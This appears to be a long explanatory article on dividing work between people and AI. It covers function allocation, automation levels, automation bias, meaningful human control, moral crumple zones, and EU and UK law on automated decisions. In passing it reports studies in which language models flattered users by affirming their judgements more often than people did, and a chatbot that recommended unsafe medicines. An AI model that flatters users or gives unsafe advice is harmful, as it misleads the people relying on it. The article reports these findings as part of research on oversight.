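# Dividing work between people and AI: what counts as meaningful human involvement, and how to tell

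## How work is divided between people and machines: terms and history

Function allocation means deciding which tasks a person does and which a machine does. Engineers have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, at first for air traffic control, aircraft cockpits and industrial plants. Organisations that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) in offices and hospitals must now also decide which tasks go to the system, which stay with staff, and where a person checks the system's output. The checking causes most of the difficulty, because an organisation can place a person at the end of an automated process without giving them the time, information or authority to change anything. This is why, under data protection law, it matters whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful.

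The problem arises in two settings. In one, AI produces work and a worker checks it, as when a programmer reviews code that a model wrote or a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked. In the other, AI helps an employer decide whom to hire, which shifts to assign and whom to dismiss. A recruiter or manager checks the system's output, but a mistake harms the applicant or worker, who often cannot see that output. Mistakes are also harder to find in this setting, because faulty code often fails visibly, while an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

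In both settings the organisation usually hands over some of the tasks that make up a job, and the others remain. *Impacts of machine learning on work* gives the example of a computer user support specialist. Software may be able to answer users' technical questions, but someone must still notice the problem, collect the information the software needs, explain the diagnosis to the user and carry out the repair.

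Screening job applications can be divided in a similar way. The employer sets the criteria for the post, collects the applications, and extracts the relevant facts, such as qualifications and years of experience. It then compares each applicant with the criteria, which may produce a score or a ranking. Finally, it chooses whom to interview, sends the invitations and rejections, and answers applicants who complain of an error. A person or an AI system could do any of these steps. One recruiter might write the criteria and leave the rest to software, while another might use software only to extract the facts. Both their employers could truthfully say that a person takes part in the screening, although the two recruiters have very different influence over who gets an interview.

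### The Fitts list and the objection to it

The first well-known attempt at a general rule for dividing tasks came from aviation. In a 1951 report for the US National Research Council, the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues asked what people and machines should each do in a future air traffic control system. They answered with eleven statements, now known as the Fitts list.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
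|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling the relevant part when needed | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
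| Reasoning inductively (from cases to a general principle) | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Measurements supported some entries. In one cited experiment, pilots were blindfolded and disoriented in flight, then shown their instruments. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft, and an autopilot would have responded much faster. The authors admitted that they had little more than informed opinion for other points, and added that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do.

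That caution was justified. No machine could reason inductively in 1951, but machine learning systems now routinely learn general patterns from examples, and several entries in the left-hand column no longer separate people from machines. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, conceded this about individual entries but defended the list as a theory. They argued that it captures the main regularity in how automation happens: designers automate the functions that machines perform better than people, and automating other functions makes little sense. They also cited a 1997 review that described the list, or some variant of it, as still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, returned to it for an experiment on a physical task that a person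 and a robot share.

In 1962 Fitts wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make his list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Dekker and Woods (2002) made a more basic objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, whose title plays on the list's nickname ("men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Critics use the term "substitution myth" for the assumption that a machine simply takes a person's place in an otherwise unchanged process.

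In the screening example, suppose an employer gives the scoring of applications to software because it scores faster and more consistently. The recruiter now has to notice when the software has misread a CV, judge when to depart from a score, and explain to an applicant a ranking that the recruiter did not produce. None of these tasks existed before, so comparing people and machines at scoring could not have settled who should do them.

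De Winter and Dodou replied that theories of human and machine teamwork are hard to test and give designers no explicit answer about whether to automate a given function. The reply has some force, since an employer does have to decide whether to buy the scoring software. But it doesn't resolve the objection, because comparing performance can identify tasks that a machine might take over, and the employer must then design the job that remains. A standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, combines the two concerns. Under its *Automation* chapter, designers of US aviation systems may automate a function only if this improves system performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or task performance.

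### Levels and stages of automation

The Fitts list sorts whole functions into two columns, one for people and one for machines, but a person and a machine often share a function. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation that became the standard way to describe this sharing. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 and adds a screening example for each level.

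| Level | What the computer does | In screening job applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The recruiter reads every application unaided |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | Software lists every applicant, unranked |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software picks out 20 applicants for five interviews |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software proposes a shortlist of five |
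| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Letters go out once the recruiter approves the shortlist |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Letters go out at 5 p.m. unless the recruiter stops them |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Letters go out and the recruiter receives a report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The recruiter can look up the results |
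| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Software reports only the cases it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | No recruiter takes part |

Two common phrases correspond to levels on this scale. A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, as at level 5. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when needed, as at level 6. Both phrases describe an opportunity to intervene, however the person uses it. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections in ten minutes is in the loop but almost certainly rubber-stamping, that is, approving outputs without considering whether they are right.

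Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. In screening job applicants, for example, software might extract facts from CVs unsupervised, rank the applicants, and leave the choice of interviewees entirely to a recruiter. Judged by that last choice alone, this arrangement would be low on the scale. But if the software misses a qualification in a CV, it may rank the applicant so low that the recruiter never opens the file. The recruiter has real authority over the choice, but only over what the earlier stages pass on. People can also have authority without taking part in any of the four stages, as when whoever writes the selection criteria affects every applicant without having to look at an application.

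Researchers still sort systems by the ten levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied them to 36 papers on software that shares the analysis of visual data with its user. Only five levels appeared, and 20 of the papers described systems at level 3, where the software offers a few options. Sheridan had remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

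The main criticism is that the scale has only one dimension, so every increase in automation counts as a loss of human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, proposed two separate axes, one for automation and one for human control. An airbag is high on automation and low on human control, because nobody has time to intervene in a crash. Playing the piano is the reverse. A surgical robot can be high on both, since its automation lets the surgeon make more precise incisions. Shneiderman argued from examples and did not measure either axis, but the examples are enough to show that automation and human control can vary independently.

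Suppose two employers use software that sends out rejections and then reports them to a recruiter, which is level 7 on the ten-level scale. One employer's recruiter wrote the scoring rules, tested them on past applications and can reverse any result, while the other's receives a weekly total. Both employers are at the same level. The scale is useful for describing who acts first and who can stop whom, but much less useful for describing how far a person shapes the result.

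### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. A doctor shows this bias by abandoning a correct diagnosis because software suggests a wrong one. The bias can also lead to a failure to act, as when a radiologist passes over a visible tumour because the software didn't mark that part of the scan.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A shop manager who sees a sales forecast go badly wrong may go back to guessing, even though the forecasts are more accurate than the guesses in most weeks.

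Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. A radiologist and a program that tend to miss different tumours could achieve it, if the radiologist can tell which of the program's marks to believe. This is harder when the radiologist accepts the program's errors (automation bias) or rejects its correct findings (algorithm aversion). An organisation that adds a reviewer to an accurate system is often counting on complementarity, which is not guaranteed.

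### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The most influential argument for doubting that people can reliably check automated systems comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). *Ironies of Automation* is about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, yet leave them every task the designers cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and she argued that automation makes people bad at both.

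Her argument about monitoring starts from laboratory studies of vigilance, which had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

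Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. The plant uses a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, so even an operator who never tired could not check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. And if the designers chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

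Taking over raises different problems. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a novice. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall it reliably only if they use it often and see the results. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Emergencies also tend to require unusual actions and above-average skill. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from manual control, which the next generation would not have.

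Parts of this were already in a 1951 National Research Council report, which warned against assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down, and recommended that machines monitor people instead. As de Winter and Dodou pointed out, the report also foresaw that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of their manual flying skill. Bainbridge connected the two problems and showed that better automation makes them worse, because the more rarely a system fails, the less there is for the operator to see and the less practice the operator gets. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

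Her remedies all had drawbacks. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. The computer could make decisions by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. She advised against raising the computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That warning is relevant to the seeded error test, in which organisations that use AI can now plant known wrong outputs in a reviewer's queue to see how many the reviewer corrects.

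*AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which AI agents do the tasks and a person monitors them. The argument only partly fits this work. Someone who reviews drafts or job applications has something to read in every case, unlike an operator watching a dial that hardly moves, so the half-hour limit may not apply in the same form. A reviewer can also often take longer over a decision than an operator whose plant is failing. Her points about the loss of practice and the difficulty of checking a system that outperforms its checker apply more directly. Bainbridge reasoned from a small number of studies and from experience of industrial plants. Researchers have since tested both halves of her argument by measuring how often people who work with AI catch its errors and how well they perform once it is taken away.

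## Meaningful human control as an idea about work

Bainbridge doubted that an operator could reliably check a machine that outperformed them. Opponents of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, later had to decide what a person must know and be able to do to count as controlling a machine. In 2013 Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Diplomats and scholars took up the phrase because it describes the quality of a person's control and not just their position, as "in the loop" does.

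Few people who used the phrase "meaningful human control" said exactly what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offered a definition general enough for civilian technology. Their civilian example was the self-driving car, but the definition also applies to more ordinary work, such as when software proposes a supermarket's weekly shift schedule and a manager approves it.

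### Tracking and tracing

The definition adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their theory, people control an action when the process that produces their decision responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to help an injured person fails to respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted software as part of the process that produces a decision, and turned the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

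Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a method tracks a fact if it would report the fact if it were true and would not report it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

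The supermarket's software could fail in the same way. Perhaps it gives late shifts only to full-time staff, and parents of small children avoid them only because most of them work part-time. The schedules would seem to take childcare into account, but a full-time employee who had a baby would still be given late shifts. The manager's approval fixes this if the manager notices the problem and moves the shift. If the manager approves every schedule without checking it, the software and the manager together still do not track childcare, the reason that matters.

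Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. Someone can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink. Likewise, a manager who cannot change Friday's schedule may be responsible for having agreed in January to software that allows no changes. Users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible.

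Tracing can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The vendor's engineers may know that their software handles childcare badly but assume that managers will correct it. The managers may accept responsibility for the schedule but believe that the software has already dealt with childcare. Tracing then fails because no single person both knows about the problem and feels responsible for the schedule.

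The definition of tracking leaves open whose reasons count, a weakness that matters a good deal at work. The reasons could be the operator's, the designer's or a legislator's. The authors discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it follows the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. They accept this result because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. But it is hard to reconcile with their requirement that a system respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, which would surely include the safety of civilians. The same difficulty arises with scheduling software that minimises wage costs and leaves staff too little rest. The software tracks the employer's reasons and not the employees', so whether it counts as under control depends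 on a moral judgement that the definition doesn't supply.

### Effective oversight by one person

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) took the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, then identified four conditions a person needs to do that.

- **Causal power.** The manager can change the schedule or its effects. An edit button doesn't count if the software reverses every edit overnight. The authors call this a "pseudo-option".
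- **Epistemic access.** The manager knows enough about the software, the risk and the possible remedies to choose a suitable one. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The manager can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's attention wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** The manager wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests.

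Sterz and colleagues think that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and that the person's oversight is effective if they also have fitting intentions. All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues do not set a threshold, so an employer has to decide how much risk to accept before using the conditions to judge whether oversight is adequate.

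A person can lack fitting intentions without malice. The paper describes a human resources manager who must both invite the best candidates to interview and check the software for unfairness. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. A supermarket manager whose bonus depends on low wage costs faces a similar conflict when checking schedules for understaffing.

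The two accounts often agree, but they come apart in cases like these:

| Case | Tracking and tracing | Conditions of Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A manager who understands the software uses it to cut the hours of a union organiser | Under control, if the manager's reasons are the ones that count | Ineffective, because the manager's intentions do not fit the role |
| A manager approves schedules without understanding them, but a head-office planner set up the software well, understands it and accepts responsibility | Can be under control, through the planner | The manager's oversight is ineffective |
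| Nobody reviews the schedules, but the planner uses the software only where it is known to work | Can be under control | No effective oversight, unless the planner also supervises the software in use |

The verdicts differ because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess a whole system, including its history, while Sterz and colleagues assess a person in a particular role. Tracing is better for deciding who should answer for a harmful schedule. The four conditions are more useful to an employer deciding whether a manager's approval is worth having, and they also reveal the abuse in the union case, which tracking may miss.

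### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Both accounts assume that the person is there to keep the system's behaviour in check. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that lawmakers want people in automated processes for many other reasons, and rarely say which. They use the term "MABA-MABA trap", after the nickname of the Fitts list, for the habit of answering every worry about an algorithm by adding a person. The table gives the nine roles they identify, with examples from the supermarket.

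| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for individual circumstances, counter bias | The manager moves a shift that clashes with approved leave |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | The manager draws up the schedule by hand during an outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | The manager explains to an employee why she has three late shifts |
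| Dignitary | Ensure that the people affected are not treated as mere data | The manager hears requests before hours become final |
| Accountability | Answer for the result, legally or morally | The manager signs the schedule and answers for missed rest breaks |
| Stand-in | Show that the organisation has done something about automation | A signature satisfies company policy |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No shift can change until the manager approves it |
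| Warm body | Preserve a human job | The store keeps its scheduling clerk |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it | The clerk enters requests and passes on the results |

These roles require different powers and knowledge. The manager must be able to change the schedule to correct errors in it, but only needs to understand how the software produced it to justify it. A person whose only function is to absorb liability may need neither power nor knowledge.

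A design that serves one role can therefore damage another. Suppose the supermarket holds managers accountable for schedule changes by making them write a report on each one. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who doubt they can justify an override may let the system's output stand. The rule would then strengthen accountability but weaken correction. Or suppose the software sends the manager only the schedules it marks as doubtful. The manager has more time for each and may correct more errors, but most employees no longer have a person consider their hours, which defeats the dignitary purpose.

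Even where the role is clear, a person may perform it badly. Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. Review seems to have helped, though the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. But the reviewers still did not do their job of correcting errors, since almost half of the findings they reviewed were wrong.

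### The moral crumple zone

Accountability is the easiest of these roles to assign to someone who cannot carry it out. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, and this protects the technology's reputation.

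One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and the gauge that operators relied on misled them. Managers had also tolerated weeks of trouble with the clogged equipment where the accident began.

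The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how rules can create a crumple zone in advance. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish points out that the pilot is then the only component that can officially malfunction.

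The people in these cases did make mistakes, but Elish objects to how much of the blame they received. As a counterexample, she describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software fault gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case, the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had assigned fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. Elish concluded that crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. Her cases show how crumple zones form, but a handful of famous accidents cannot show how common they are.

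Crootof and colleagues add the case of the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017 after its crew lost track of which station was steering. Ten sailors died. The notification showing which station had control was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. In healthcare, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a chatbot that recommends unsafe medicines and a nurse who takes the blame for not catching the error.

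Experiments support part of Elish's argument. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI shared responsibility for a failure, people shifted responsibility towards the person, sometimes even when they were that person. So journalists and courts are not the only ones who blame the human partner. But the experiments concerned shared responsibility, so they do not show that people also blame an operator who had no real control.

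Overseers in that position seem to see things differently. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had a meaningful choice. They would be right according to Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person without causal power is not morally responsible. If an employer requires a manager's signature but gives the manager no real choice, others may blame the manager for an outcome to which the manager feels little connection.

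### Whose control over whose work?

In all of this, "human control" means control over a machine, and the employees who work the shifts barely appear except as people a manager should consider. Labour process theory, a tradition in the sociology of work, starts with those employees.

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Harry Braverman (1974) argued that management in capitalist firms separates the planning of work from its execution. His main evidence was the "scientific management" of the engineer Frederick Taylor, who advised managers to collect skilled workers' knowledge, plan the work in a separate office and issue detailed instructions. Braverman saw the same pattern in programmed machine tools, which let employers move decisions from the machinist to a programmer. He expected this to cause deskilling, a fall in the skill that jobs demand.

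Critics replied that skill often rises. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) found that as computers spread through the American economy, work shifted from routine tasks towards problem-solving and communication. This is evidence against a general decline in skill, although particular occupations can lose skill while the average rises. Other critics argued that workers keep more discretion than Braverman allowed. Andrew Friedman (1977) observed that managers often give skilled workers "responsible autonomy" because they need those workers' cooperation. Michael Burawoy (1979), who worked as a machine operator in a Chicago factory, found that operators treated their production targets as a game and kept some control over their pace. Separating planning from execution is better understood as something managers often attempt, with varying success, than as a law of economic development.

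Even in this weaker form, the theory reveals a gap in the accounts of control over AI. Suppose a warehouse planner understands the software that directs every packer's movements, endorses its instructions and accepts responsibility for them. The system meets the tracing condition even though the packers decide nothing. When the employer controls the system better, workers may even have less control over their own work, because the planner can now specify tasks that used to depend on the packers' judgement. In the supermarket, by contrast, employees who are allowed to swap shifts among themselves have some control over their working lives but none over the software.

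The manager's job has changed too, from planning the schedule to approving a plan that the software has made. This matters for oversight as well as job satisfaction. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and theories of job design, connects autonomy and stimulating tasks with the self-control that overseers need. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override a system's outputs just to feel needed. These are reasonable expectations from the psychology of work, not measurements of how many errors such overseers miss.

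### Does oversight depend on relationships?

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends less on pairing one person with one machine than on relationships among the people around them. Professionals develop expertise by working with others, so their ability to oversee AI depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. Banks expects AI to weaken some of these relationships, because professionals who get a confident answer from it may stop asking colleagues for advice.

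The accidents above give this argument some support. On Flight 447, one pilot pushed the controls forward while another pulled back, and neither knew what the other was doing. Relations with developers mattered in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes. According to Crootof and colleagues, Boeing misled the US regulator about an automated flight-control system, so pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it. Individual pilots could not have made up for that missing information by being more diligent.

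The evidence that AI displaces advice from colleagues is weaker. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. That is a reason for concern about chatbots, but the study didn't measure whether professionals consult each other less or miss more errors as a result. The finding also has little bearing on scheduling software that doesn't converse with its users.

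Much of the argument can also be restated in the terms of Sterz and colleagues, with co-workers and employees as sources of epistemic access. Good relationships cannot replace the other conditions. If employees tell the manager that they have too little rest, and the manager and the vendor's engineer both agree, nothing improves unless one of them is allowed to change the settings. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also spread oversight across several people: some correct individual outputs, others watch the system's performance over time, and others enforce legal and contractual obligations. But they insist that an organisation assign these duties explicitly, because oversight does not arise by itself.

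Relationships are most likely to matter when the evidence of an error is spread across several people. The employee knows about the new baby, the manager sees the late shift, and the engineer knows that the software receives no information about childcare. None of them can identify the fault alone, however attentive they are. But a manager with the right authority and knowledge can correct a shift that clashes with approved leave without talking to anyone. A direct test of Banks's argument would keep the software and the reviewers' authority the same, vary the reviewers' contact with colleagues and affected employees, and compare how many errors of each kind they corrected.

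## Legal tests of meaningful human involvement

If a recruiter approves every rejection without opening a file, the law may still treat the employer's decisions as automated. EU, British and Californian law each set out how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated. Two other EU laws, on AI systems and on platform work, impose duties even when a person does contribute.

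### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost every organisation in the EU that handles personal data, and many outside it that sell to people there or track their behaviour. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for someone or affect them to a similar degree. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that a French law of 1978 already barred courts from assessing human behaviour solely by automated means.

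Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Uber's €825 million fine involved decisions of this kind.

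An employer can avoid all this by having a person take part in the decision, but the regulation does not define "solely". The EU's data protection authorities jointly defined it in guidelines that they revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decisions remain solely automated. The organisation should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

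The guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators work from them. They are hard to apply because records can show a reviewer's authority and competence but not whether the reviewer actually influenced the decision. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections in ten minutes may have full authority, long experience and every CV on the screen, and only the speed suggests that the recruiter used none of it.

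The guidelines also illustrate the contract exception with a recruitment case. A popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications may find it impossible to identify suitable candidates without first using software to remove irrelevant applications. Automated sifting may then be necessary for entering into a contract. The argument is much weaker for an employer with 400 applications, and the guidelines don't specify how many applications are enough.

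In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA calculated a score for them. When the applicant asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA gave only an outline of its method, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The court disagreed. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender counted as making a decision. The agency would not owe the applicant an explanation of the score, and the lender could not give one because it didn't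 know how the agency had calculated it. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The ruling was about credit, but its reasoning extends to a company that scores job applicants for employers. If recruiters reject nearly everyone below a certain score, the scoring company may be making the decision, even if the employer's procedures require human review. The court did not say how heavily the decision-maker must rely on the score. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show this reliance, because a recruiter who reads every file carefully will also agree with an accurate score most of the time. The deciding factor is whether the recruiter would have noticed and acted if the score had been wrong.

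According to Rijo, a February 2025 ruling requires organisations to explain to the affected person the procedure and principles they actually applied. They cannot refuse by citing a trade secret, and must instead submit that claim to the competent authority or court. An employer will find it hard to give such an explanation if its reviewer never understood the score.

### The United Kingdom: same question, different consequence

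Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These put the test into the statute itself by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations that define particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not.

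An organisation that fails the British test may still lawfully make significant decisions by software alone, as long as it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use special category data, such as information on health or ethnicity.

The most detailed account of the test is a draft published on 31 March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

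- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision. If a bank raises or refuses credit limits automatically, and someone looks at a case only when the customer complains, the bank is making solely automated decisions.

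Suppose 1,000 people apply for a post, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 files closely before choosing five for interview. The recruiter is meaningfully involved in the decisions about those 50, but the other 950 applicants have received a solely automated rejection, even if the recruiter occasionally opens one of their files out of curiosity. Many firms probably screen applicants in a similar way. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that an ICO inquiry found many employers with automated recruitment are likely to be making solely automated decisions.

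In the ICO's view, designing or building a system does not count as involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Typing in the data does not count either. A head-office planner could meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition without reviewing any schedule, but the ICO would ask who looked at a particular employee's shifts that week. However, software that only applies a rule a person has already fixed, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not making a decision. An employer that automatically turns away drivers without a licence could try to rely on this, but one that ranks drivers by predicted reliability could not.

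The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is less helpful than its examples of failure because it leaves out what the human review consisted of. In the example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. If the manager has issued a warning after every flag for two years and has never asked whether the clock was wrong or the trains were cancelled, it is doubtful that the review meets the fifth criterion.

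These criteria are still a proposal. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The final version will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Organisations seem to need the guidance, as an impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

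### The EU proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would have replaced a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which had exceptions, with a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. The conditions were largely the old exceptions. The main substantive change was that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

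The main argument for the change is legal certainty. An employer with 400 applications cannot tell from the present rule whether automated sifting is "necessary", since a recruiter could read them all in a week or two. A lender that offers loans within minutes faces the same doubt. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs, and estimated that the package as a whole would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). A further argument is that a strict rule encourages token human review, because an employer has less reason to pay someone to click "approve" if it may lawfully automate the decision and offer a proper appeal.

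Opponents answer that the exception would be broad enough to defeat the rule. European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), a network of civil liberties groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. Their fear is reasonable for recruitment. Almost every hiring decision precedes a contract, so if automation could count as necessary even when a recruiter could do the same work, an employer could argue that nearly any automated screening was necessary. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention, but they could use it only after being rejected, and only if they knew enough to ask.

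The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appears to have sided with the opponents. Its first compromise text dropped the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft included a recital restating the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated processing (Agence Europe, *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*). In June the presidency listed 17 simplification measures for the GDPR and cookies, none of which concerned automated decisions (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026). In the same document, the presidency argued that simplification should not revise the GDPR's core principles, and noted governments' complaints that the Commission had not prepared an impact assessment.

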